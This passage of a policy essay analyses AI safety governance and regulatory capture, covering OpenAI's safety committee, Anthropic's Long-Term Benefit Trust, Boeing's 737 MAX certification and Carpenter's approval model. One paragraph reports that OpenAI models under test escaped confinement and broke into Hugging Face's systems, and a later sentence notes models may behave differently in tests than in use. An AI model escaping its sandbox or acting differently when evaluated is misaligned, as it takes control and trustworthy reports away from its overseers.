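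The attorneys general had anticipated this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a requirement that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second such director. It had added two directors that summer, but they joined both boards, and each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

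Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, now provides some evidence. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays at other times. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

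The committee has slowed OpenAI down at least twice, which is more than anyone has documented for the advisory boards. It is unclear how much more, because OpenAI has not published details such as which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether management minded. If management never resists the committee, that might be because it greatly respects the committee or because the committee asks only for minor delays. A model held back for safety reasons doesn't prove that the committee acted either, since management can make that decision itself, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

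The committee can also act only on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the company had informed the committee of similar earlier failures. The campaign's lawyers, who are critics of OpenAI, also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own, though it may have had help that outsiders cannot see. If the committee depends on management for information, management partly decides when the committee can use its veto.

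### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its safeguard a level higher, in the choice of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the board. That share would grow in stages to a majority within four years of the trust's creation in 2023. The trust chooses some of the directors who oversee the people reviewing models, but does not review models itself. The theory is that directors will balance profit against the public interest more fairly if they don't owe their seats to investors.

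Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. A later Anthropic announcement says they consult the company when they do. Trustees serve one-year terms, and a trustee who wants another term needs the votes of colleagues. This makes it easy to replace a trustee who does the job poorly, but also one the others find difficult.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, which gave the trust's appointees a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven board seats: four filled by the trust, two by common shareholders and one by preferred shareholders. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That ended the majority, leaving three directors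 on each side, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

The arrangement is due to change under Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which it set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects a majority of the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and that shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes, elect three. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

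If the trustees decided that the chief executive was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to work through the directors, and their three directors would need a fourth vote. If the founders controlled the nominating committee, they could reject a candidate who seemed likely to provide that vote and protect a seventh director who had sided with them. But the founders could not install their own candidate, because only the trust nominates. The seventh seat should therefore go to someone acceptable to both sides, who would decide any dispute that split the other six directors evenly. If the rule on tied votes survived the public offering, leaving the seat empty would favour the chief executive.

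Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Under what Anthropic calls failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rise as the trust gains power. Anthropic says it included these provisions because the trust is an experiment and people rarely get something like this right the first time. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the same override and two routes that require the trustees to agree to a change with either the board or stockholders.

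The figures matter a great deal, but outsiders did not have them. loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can together set it aside, though they would need the agreement of many employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its safety promises.

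Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but criticize its near-total opacity. They have a stake in the comparison because they sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes its decisions. Their complaint is still fair, because a founder who wanted to defy the trust would presumably know how many votes that took, while the public would not.

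### Changing the rule the reviewers apply

Management can sometimes change the standards for a safety review without interfering with the reviewers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. In early versions, the company pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but not if they were close behind.

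Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It said that testing had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards in the old policy, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers, were also probably beyond any single company.

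Some of these reasons are good. If rivals would carry on anyway, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing and might reduce risk very little. A company that could never revise a safety rule would also be stuck with its early mistakes, and the policy dates from a time when nobody had much experience writing one.

But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have made the argument from competition then. A promise to stop is useful mainly when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and the new version removes the promise in those circumstances. Employees and directors can no longer cite the old pledge to oppose a release. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and in February the trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board.

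OpenAI made a milder change in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules but kept its older Preparedness Framework, which governs when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. For instance, the new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the old one also covers those it uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but some of the company's stronger promises are only in the old one, which has less legal force.

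Critics usually state the second premise in terms of who controls the reviewers. These changes suggest that it should also cover who controls the rules. Even a committee that applies the rules faithfully gives management what it wants if management can change them beforehand.

### A small group or a single founder

A trust or safety committee is also a small, unelected group. Five trustees choose their own successors, and a handful of OpenAI's directors can hold back a product that hundreds of millions of people might use. The people who would be harmed by their mistakes cannot vote on who serves. A sceptic could say that such bodies merely add a few respectable people to those who already control AI.

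Defenders reply that the realistic alternative is control by one founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and critics say that he alone controls it and that xAI does whatever Elon Musk wants. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* similarly contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX's public offering concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven each get one vote on how to use their special share.

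The number of people who control a company's safety decisions matters for safety if developers differ in how much risk they will take. One reckless founder can start something that the caution of all the others cannot undo, and a group is less likely than an individual to be extremely reckless. But a founder with sole control who became frightened could stop a project overnight, while a committee might still be waiting for conclusive evidence. The freedom to act alone could be valuable if the industry were heading for disaster by default.

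As a defence of trusts, though, the reply depends on what the trust is compared with. Without its trust, Anthropic would have seven founders in charge rather than one. Together they would hold 50.1% of the votes and could elect the whole board. Compared with that company, the trust makes control less concentrated, because the founders cannot choose the trust's three directors and need its agreement to fill the seventh seat.

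The same arrangement concentrates control more than the structure of an ordinary listed company does. The trust and the founders will together be able to elect every director, however many shares the public buys (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places it in the same tradition as the founder-controlled companies that the trust's defenders cite as examples to avoid. Ordinary shareholders might not serve the public any better, since most of them buy shares to make money. But the structure protects the founders, as well as the trust's directors, from impatient investors.

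The second premise therefore holds for Google, whose management gained a say over its own critics, but it is much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust both take some control away from management. Their weaknesses depend less on who appoints the reviewers than critics tend to suppose, and more on who supplies their information, who can rewrite their rules, and who could leave and take the company's value with them. Neither body is publicly known to have resisted a management that was determined to go ahead. OpenAI's old board did resist management, though over its chief executive rather than a model, and held out for five days.

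## How the reviewed come to shape the reviewer

The critique's third premise is that companies under review will come to shape an outside reviewer's standards, even though they cannot appoint a government agency's staff or rewrite its rules as they can with their own committees. Economists have made similar arguments since the 1970s, and aviation offers a well-documented case in which people died. The evidence on AI is thinner, and much of it points towards rules that are too weak, whereas critics of safety review usually warn about rules that are too burdensome.

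### Why five firms can outlobby a hundred million households

George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) treats the state's power to ban, compel, tax and pay as a resource that industries try to use. Because a cash subsidy draws in new firms that want a share, established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out, handicap substitute products or fix prices. In one of Stigler's examples, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways, a difference that concern for the roads would not explain.

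Such rules can survive even when they cost the public more than they bring the industry. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and brings five firms $30 million each. The public loses $200 million and the firms gain $150 million. But an afternoon spent studying the rule would take more than $2 worth of a household's time, while each firm can hire a team of lawyers and still keep most of its gain. Five firms can also agree fairly easily on who pays for the lobbying. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took this part of the argument from the economist Mancur Olson.

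In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, though it became the standard source for the idea. His admirers now tend to think he went too far. A ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, calls the article's account of the captured regulator overstated but highly provocative. Peltzman says Stigler often treated the possibility that regulation would go astray as a firm rule.

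The theory is also less helpful when both sides are concentrated. A handful of frontier developers have a lot to gain from favourable AI rules, but so do chip makers, venture capital firms and companies that publish open-weight models. Stigler's reasoning suggests that the public will do badly in this contest, but it doesn't predict which companies will win.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule that serves private interests can win public support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have secured the ban without the Baptists' moral case. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation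 of the Day* (2025), Yandle says that firms and unions want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change, and that a well-constructed rule can do this while citizens believe it exists only for their own benefit.

The theory does not show that a rule backed by such a coalition is bad, since the Baptists may be right even if the bootleggers profit. Self-interest is more likely to distort the form of the rule. In 1977 the US Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal, which would have been a cheaper way for some plants to cut pollution.

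R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory's roles are easy to apply to the other side too. Some academics oppose strict rules on AI because they believe in open science, and some investors do because they own shares in start-ups. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, describes how an industry can claim regulatory capture to fend off regulation. Yandle himself called his theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it is probably best used as a reason to read the details of a rule closely.

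### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and a suspicious coalition is not enough to prove it. They say that anyone who claims an industry deliberately turned regulation towards its own interest should first give an account of the public interest that others can dispute. The accuser should also show that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

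They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or replaced the agency. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation worse, but the public still benefits from it. Most of the remedies differ between the two, since it makes little sense to abolish an agency that still does some good.

Stigler mainly had in mind rules that an industry builds up to protect itself. Carpenter describes a second kind of capture, corrosive capture, in which the industry weakens the rules that restrain it. The two kinds have opposite effects on a regulated firm's costs, and they can have opposite effects on its rivals.

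Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, list 15 mechanisms by which an industry can influence policy. Most of them fit into five broader channels:

- **Information.** The reviewer depends on the company for facts about the product, and the company chooses which ones to share.
- **Money.** Companies pay for political campaigns, research, events or the reviewers' own salaries.
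- **Careers.** Officials come from the industry or hope to work there later.
- **Shared outlook.** Reviewers come to see problems as the industry does, because they know its people, resemble them or admire them.
- **Agenda-setting.** The company defines the problem before anyone debates the answer.

All of these can be innocent. An agency that never spoke to engineers would write worse rules, and Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to an outcome against the public interest.

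### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long appointed private individuals to check on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of its own employees for this purpose. The company selected, paid and managed them, but they represented the FAA in their certification work. The unit eventually had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The rationale was sensible, since the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers who knew each aircraft as well as its builder did.

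The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In its final form, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

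Two official investigations reconstructed how the FAA came to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. The Department of Transportation's inspector general published a chronology the same year and a fuller report on certification and delegation in February 2021.

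Boeing's motive was commercial. It was losing orders to a new Airbus model, and it wanted to tell airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

Boeing first influenced what the FAA would examine closely. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting that the House staff obtained, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. The description mattered because the FAA gives closer attention to new functions than to modified old ones.

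The FAA's reliance on Boeing for information did the most damage. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

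Delegation made this ignorance worse as the project went on, because an agency that hands over a plan that looks routine is poorly placed to notice when it stops being routine. The inspector general found that the FAA first gave Boeing's unit responsibility for 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and that the unit had 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Boeing had financial influence over the delegates because it paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

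Shared outlook is harder to document, but the House staff found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. One concerned protecting the MAX's rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart. The managers may simply have found Boeing's engineers more convincing, but the House staff thought the FAA had become too deferential.

The evidence that reviewers' careers influence their decisions is weaker. The official who ran the FAA's safety division from mid-2017 had just spent about four years at the aerospace industry's trade association, which wanted more delegation. But the FAA had certified the MAX that March, so his appointment cannot explain the approval. It might have affected the agency's response to the Lion Air crash. An FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and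 the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Nobody has shown that his previous job influenced that decision.

A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that delegation was effective. If they did follow the process, then the process itself let Boeing decide how much the FAA knew about a safety-critical system. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020.

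By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is good evidence of weak capture. Almost everyone agrees that the public wanted safe aircraft, and the 2013 minutes record an intention to avoid scrutiny. But American commercial flying remained very safe overall, so the public would have gained nothing from abolishing the FAA.

It was also corrosive capture, because Boeing got a lighter review for its own aircraft rather than a heavier one for Airbus. A lighter review can still help an incumbent against newcomers. The FAA certified the MAX as an amendment to the original 737's certificate, which excused Boeing from some newer requirements, including one on cockpit alerts. A start-up with a new airliner would have had to meet them all.

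### Metcalf's case that AI is especially exposed

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in a 2025 article in *AI & Society* that safety rules for AI have enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* cites three reasons from him: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still lost track of one piece of software. An agency reviewing AI models might face a system that did not exist a year earlier and whose developer employs most of the people who understand it.

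According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the article, Metcalf expects captured rules to entrench incumbents and harm both smaller developers and the public, and he finds existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. The summary also cites surveys in which 62% to 79% of people supported regulating AI. In Yandle's terms, these many supporters are Baptists, who could help a self-interested rule pass a legislature.

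He gives good reasons to expect AI companies to influence their reviewers, but little basis for predicting what the companies will ask for. A developer that knows more than its regulator could exaggerate the dangers of small open-weight models or play down those of its own models.

### What 17 policy experts feared

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in academia, government and civil society who had watched the lobbying. Most of the experts were American, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed the experts a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most.

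Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13. Ten interviewees named industry influence over academic research, and nine named companies' selective release of information. The published abstract by Wei and colleagues also lists influence through the media and through the high status of technology executives, with seven each. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as important at the time. Money mattered less directly, for instance because academics who study large models often need a company's computing power.

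Agenda-setting matters most for the third premise, because it includes writing the standards used in review. Interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 had set the starting point for regulation. If a legislature borrows a company's policy, the company has drafted the standard for its own review. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial, and a legislature with no other draft might do worse starting from nothing. The same worry applies to the standards body that leading AI companies plan to fund.

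Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, higher computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced, and moving duties from the firms that build general-purpose models to the firms that use them. Only three discussed the usual critique, that companies use regulation against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said developers had not yet made enough money from AI for this to be a goal, and the other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

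The first of these reasons is weaker now that the leading developers have large businesses to protect. The second applies better to entrants at the frontier than to the small laboratories and open-source groups that build cheaper models.

The sample has limits too. Wei and colleagues recruited people through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals, and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Only two interviewees came from government, a current and a former congressional staffer. People at advocacy groups and think tanks may be more inclined than a start-up founder to worry about weak rules. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts thought a channel important, but that does not show that it changed a law. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

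### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in press coverage. They drew up a list of 27 patterns in five categories, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a larger set that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. (AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, the team's own summary, describes all 100 as articles published around the four events, which is true only of the Reuters set.)

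The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of Reuters' articles, while the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The forum's high rates are unsurprising because the researchers had already judged those articles relevant to capture. Reuters' low rates may reflect how rarely a news agency mentions lobbying in a report on a summit.

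The patterns were also hard to recognise. Two people read each article separately and initially chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no pattern in common. They then resolved their differences through discussion and dropped instances where one of them still found the evidence insufficient. This procedure is reasonable, but another pair of readers might well have reached a total noticeably different from 249.

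Some of what they counted would not be capture on a stricter definition. Their category "elusion of law" includes companies that disregarded or misread existing laws on copyright, privacy, labour and competition. Breaking a rule does not change it, although a regulator that never punishes violations may end up changing the rule in practice. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler version, in which companies present encryption or synthetic data as protecting privacy but can also use them to put their data operations beyond the reach of existing law.

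The study by Birhane and colleagues is useful mainly as a record of what companies and their allies argue for in public. The researchers say it does not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. It identifies 11 recurring arguments that accompanied the patterns, led by the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape. None of the 11 calls for stricter binding rules. None of the ten most common patterns fell in the category that covers consortium standards and pressure on competitors. This agrees with Wei's interviewees, though private efforts to shut out rivals would rarely make the news.

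### Heavy rules or weak ones

The two diagnoses predict different behaviour, so better evidence could separate them.

| What to examine | If companies want rules that shut out rivals | If companies want weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private comments on draft laws | Requests for licences and for tests that cover small developers | Requests for exemptions, higher thresholds and voluntary codes |
| Entrants' lobbying | They oppose rules that incumbents support | They lobby on the same side as incumbents |
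| Enforcement | Strict for newcomers, lenient for incumbents | Lenient for nearly everyone |
| Incumbents' value when a legislature drops a rule | Falls | Rises |

Private comments deserve more weight than public ones, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose systems. The lobbying is more consistent with wanting weak rules than with the plan to shut out rivals that the testimony alone would suggest, though a company can want different things in different places.

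Entrants have also mostly resisted regulation. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the French start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill aimed mainly at models that cost over $100 million to train. Anthropic was a partial exception because it concluded, after the bill was amended, that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

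Some requests fit both diagnoses. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a rule is weak for them because it changes nothing, but it burdens competitors that have to catch up. A call for national regulation is just as ambiguous, since a mild national law can override stricter state laws. Classifying either request would require comparing the rule with what each firm did before it and with the rules it displaced.

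Weak rules can even be worse than none. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a specific use. If a weak safety rule falls mainly on the specialist, the two can invest less in safety than they would with no rule, plausibly because the builder leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable rules on both can leave both better off. This is only a model, but the weak-rule case resembles the shift of duties from builders to users that Wei's experts described. It would also meet Carpenter and Moss's test for strong capture, because the public would do better without the rule.

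The third premise is therefore fairly convincing as a claim about political power, since AI companies can shape the standards that reviewers apply and, by most accounts, do. It is much less convincing as a claim about market share, because if companies mainly use their influence to get lighter rules, many of their smaller competitors benefit too. In that case, the people who lose most are those who needed effective review.

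## Why honest review can still favour large firms

The critique's fourth premise, that even honest review burdens entrants more than large firms, does not depend on lobbying. It is easy to illustrate with numbers, but how strong it is depends a lot on which entrants one has in mind.

### What a fixed cost does

Suppose every new AI model must pass a review that costs $3 million and takes three months. One company has annual revenue of $10 billion and expects its new model to bring in $1 billion in the first year. Another has annual revenue of $20 million and expects its model to bring in $12 million. These figures are illustrative.

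| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Review fee | $3 million (0.03% of revenue) | $3 million (15%) |
| Sales lost during the delay | $250 million (2.5%) | $3 million (15%) |
| Total | $253 million (2.53%) | $6 million (30%) |

The large company loses about 40 times as many dollars, so it has a real reason to lobby against delay, but it can survive the loss. The small company has to pay its staff while it waits. If it has nine months of cash, the delay uses up a third of it before the new model earns anything. (Some of the lost sales will merely come later, so the table probably overstates the damage to both.)

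Revenue isn't always the right measure of how heavily a review weighs on a firm. A start-up with no sales and $2 billion from investors would spend 0.15% of its capital on the same $3 million review. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several, because these models cost a great deal to train and very little to run. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, the review adds 0.3% to the cost of entry, but a group that trains a specialised model for $1 million would see its costs quadruple. A universal review would therefore do little to concentrate the frontier, which is already concentrated, but could do a lot of damage to competition behind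 it.

The obvious remedy is to exempt small firms. If the review applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small company in the example pays nothing and launches three months before its larger rival. But the exemption creates a new problem, because a company that crosses the threshold suddenly owes the whole fee.

How much this matters depends on where the threshold is. Suppose companies keep 20% of revenue as profit, and ignore the delay. A company with revenue just under a $500 million threshold makes about $100 million in profit. If it crosses the threshold and pays $3 million, it needs another $15 million in revenue to make the same profit, so it has a reason to avoid finishing the year between $500 million and $515 million. A company that doubled its revenue every year would pass through that range in about two weeks. With a threshold of $20 million, a company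 would have to grow by 75%, to $35 million, to be no worse off, and some would probably stay small instead.

### How a neutral regulator comes to prefer firms it knows

Honest review can favour incumbents in ways other than fees and delays. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model of product approval in which larger and older firms get faster decisions even though no firm has any political influence. He had the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind, but the logic also applies to licences and permits.

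The regulator in the model knows how well a drug works but not how dangerous it is. It updates its estimate of the danger as trials produce noisy evidence of harm. It treats approval as irreversible, because recalling a dangerous drug would not repair the damage to its reputation. But patients are pressing for treatment, so it can't wait forever.

The best policy is to approve the drug once its estimated danger falls below a ceiling:

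η(*t*) = δ*A* − [*S*(*t*)² / 2σ²] × *F*″

Here *A* is the regulator's payoff from approval, δ is the rate at which it discounts the future, *S*(*t*) is its remaining uncertainty at time *t*, and σ is the noise in the trials. *F*″ reflects how much the regulator gains from being able to wait for more evidence. Early on, *S* is large and the ceiling is low, so a drug has to look much safer than it would have to if the regulator were sure of the facts. As evidence accumulates, the ceiling rises towards δ*A*.

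Familiarity enters because a drug's danger depends partly on who made it. Some firms are more careful than others, and the regulator learns which by reviewing their products. Its uncertainty during a review is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*v* + *t*/σ²)

where *v* is the uncertainty it started with. To put illustrative numbers on this, let σ² be 1, and let *v* be 2 for an unknown firm and 1 for a firm the regulator knows thoroughly. The regulator needs 1.5 units of testing time to get its uncertainty about the unknown firm's drug down to 0.5. For the familiar firm it needs only 1. The newcomer has to undergo half as much testing again to reach the same level of certainty, though nobody has anything against it.

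Carpenter assumes that the regulator is neutral about risk, and familiar firms' advantage comes entirely from the value of waiting for information. Even a familiar firm with a below-average reputation for safety may get quicker approval than an unknown one whose drug did equally well in trials, provided that the reputation is not too bad and the review is fairly short.

The model gives early entrants a separate advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a drug that works for them, even if a better or cheaper one is on the way. For example, if a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug helps half of them, approving it relieves 50,000 people. A second drug that helps 90% of patients then relieves only 45,000 of those still without a treatment. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the regulator is under less pressure to approve the second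 drug and takes longer to do so, even though it is much better. If the first drug had helped only 10% of patients, the regulator would have been under more pressure to approve the second.

Review that favours early entrants helps large firms if they tend to enter new markets first, as Carpenter thinks they do in pharmaceuticals. Review delays also favour large firms, since a start-up may depend on a single product.

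He cites studies which found that the FDA decided faster for firms with more employees and more previous applications. A captured agency would be expected to show the same pattern. To tell capture from familiarity, he proposes that researchers account for how many products each firm has submitted before. If familiarity is the real cause, the advantage of large firms should then shrink, perhaps to nothing. He also warns that capture and familiarity can reinforce each other. But in his view, it is a mistake to infer capture just because large firms do better, and insulating an agency from politics won't by itself put large and small firms on equal terms.

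### How well the model fits AI

In Carpenter's model, the regulator can keep a product off the market. The US has no such regulator for general-purpose AI, so the model would mainly become relevant if a proposed review period before release became compulsory. It fits AI medical devices better, because many of them already need the FDA's permission.

The assumption about familiarity carries over to AI quite well. Leading developers release several models a year, and an evaluator who has tested five models from one developer knows how it documents its work and whether it fixes what testers find, but knows none of this about a newcomer. But this knowledge may go out of date faster than it does for drug companies, since a new training method or a change of staff can make the next model quite unlike the last. Carpenter conjectures that staff turnover at the regulator may help firms with a strong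 public reputation, because new officials will have heard of them.

Irreversibility is a particular concern with open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A reviewer worried about its reputation would therefore have good reason to wait longer before approving an open release, even if it had nothing against open-weight developers.

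The early-entrant result applies less well to AI. A drug in Carpenter's model treats one disease, whereas a general-purpose AI system has thousands of uses, and customers who already have one often want a cheaper or better one. They seem unlikely to lose interest in new systems the way Carpenter supposes patients lose interest in new drugs.

He also assumes that a drug's danger is unrelated to its quality. This is often untrue of AI, because the ability to find flaws in software helps both defenders and criminals. An entrant with a better model might therefore face a longer review, which could make the incumbent's advantage larger than in the original model. But incumbents usually have the most capable frontier models, so they might be the ones who face longer reviews. An AI model may also behave differently in tests than in use, whereas a drug acts on the body the same way in a trial. If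 it does, more testing reduces the reviewer's uncertainty less than the formula implies.

Finally, firms in the model don't choose what to submit with the reviewer in mind. Carpenter considers whether a firm would flood the regulator with frivolous applications to become familiar to it, and dismisses the possibility because drugs are so expensive to develop. Minor versions of an AI model can be cheap to develop. If reviews were cheap as well, a large developer might submit dozens of variants and become very familiar to the reviewer.

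### What happened to web vendors after Europe's data law

The best evidence that a rule can unintentionally favour large firms comes from outside AI, from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR differs from a safety review, but it makes firms audit how they handle personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of global revenue.

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host content, and these vendors often receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to about 12.5.

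The cuts fell unevenly across vendors. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17% for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

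Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6%. Google and Facebook both lost business, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% of the sites to 45.0%, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more.

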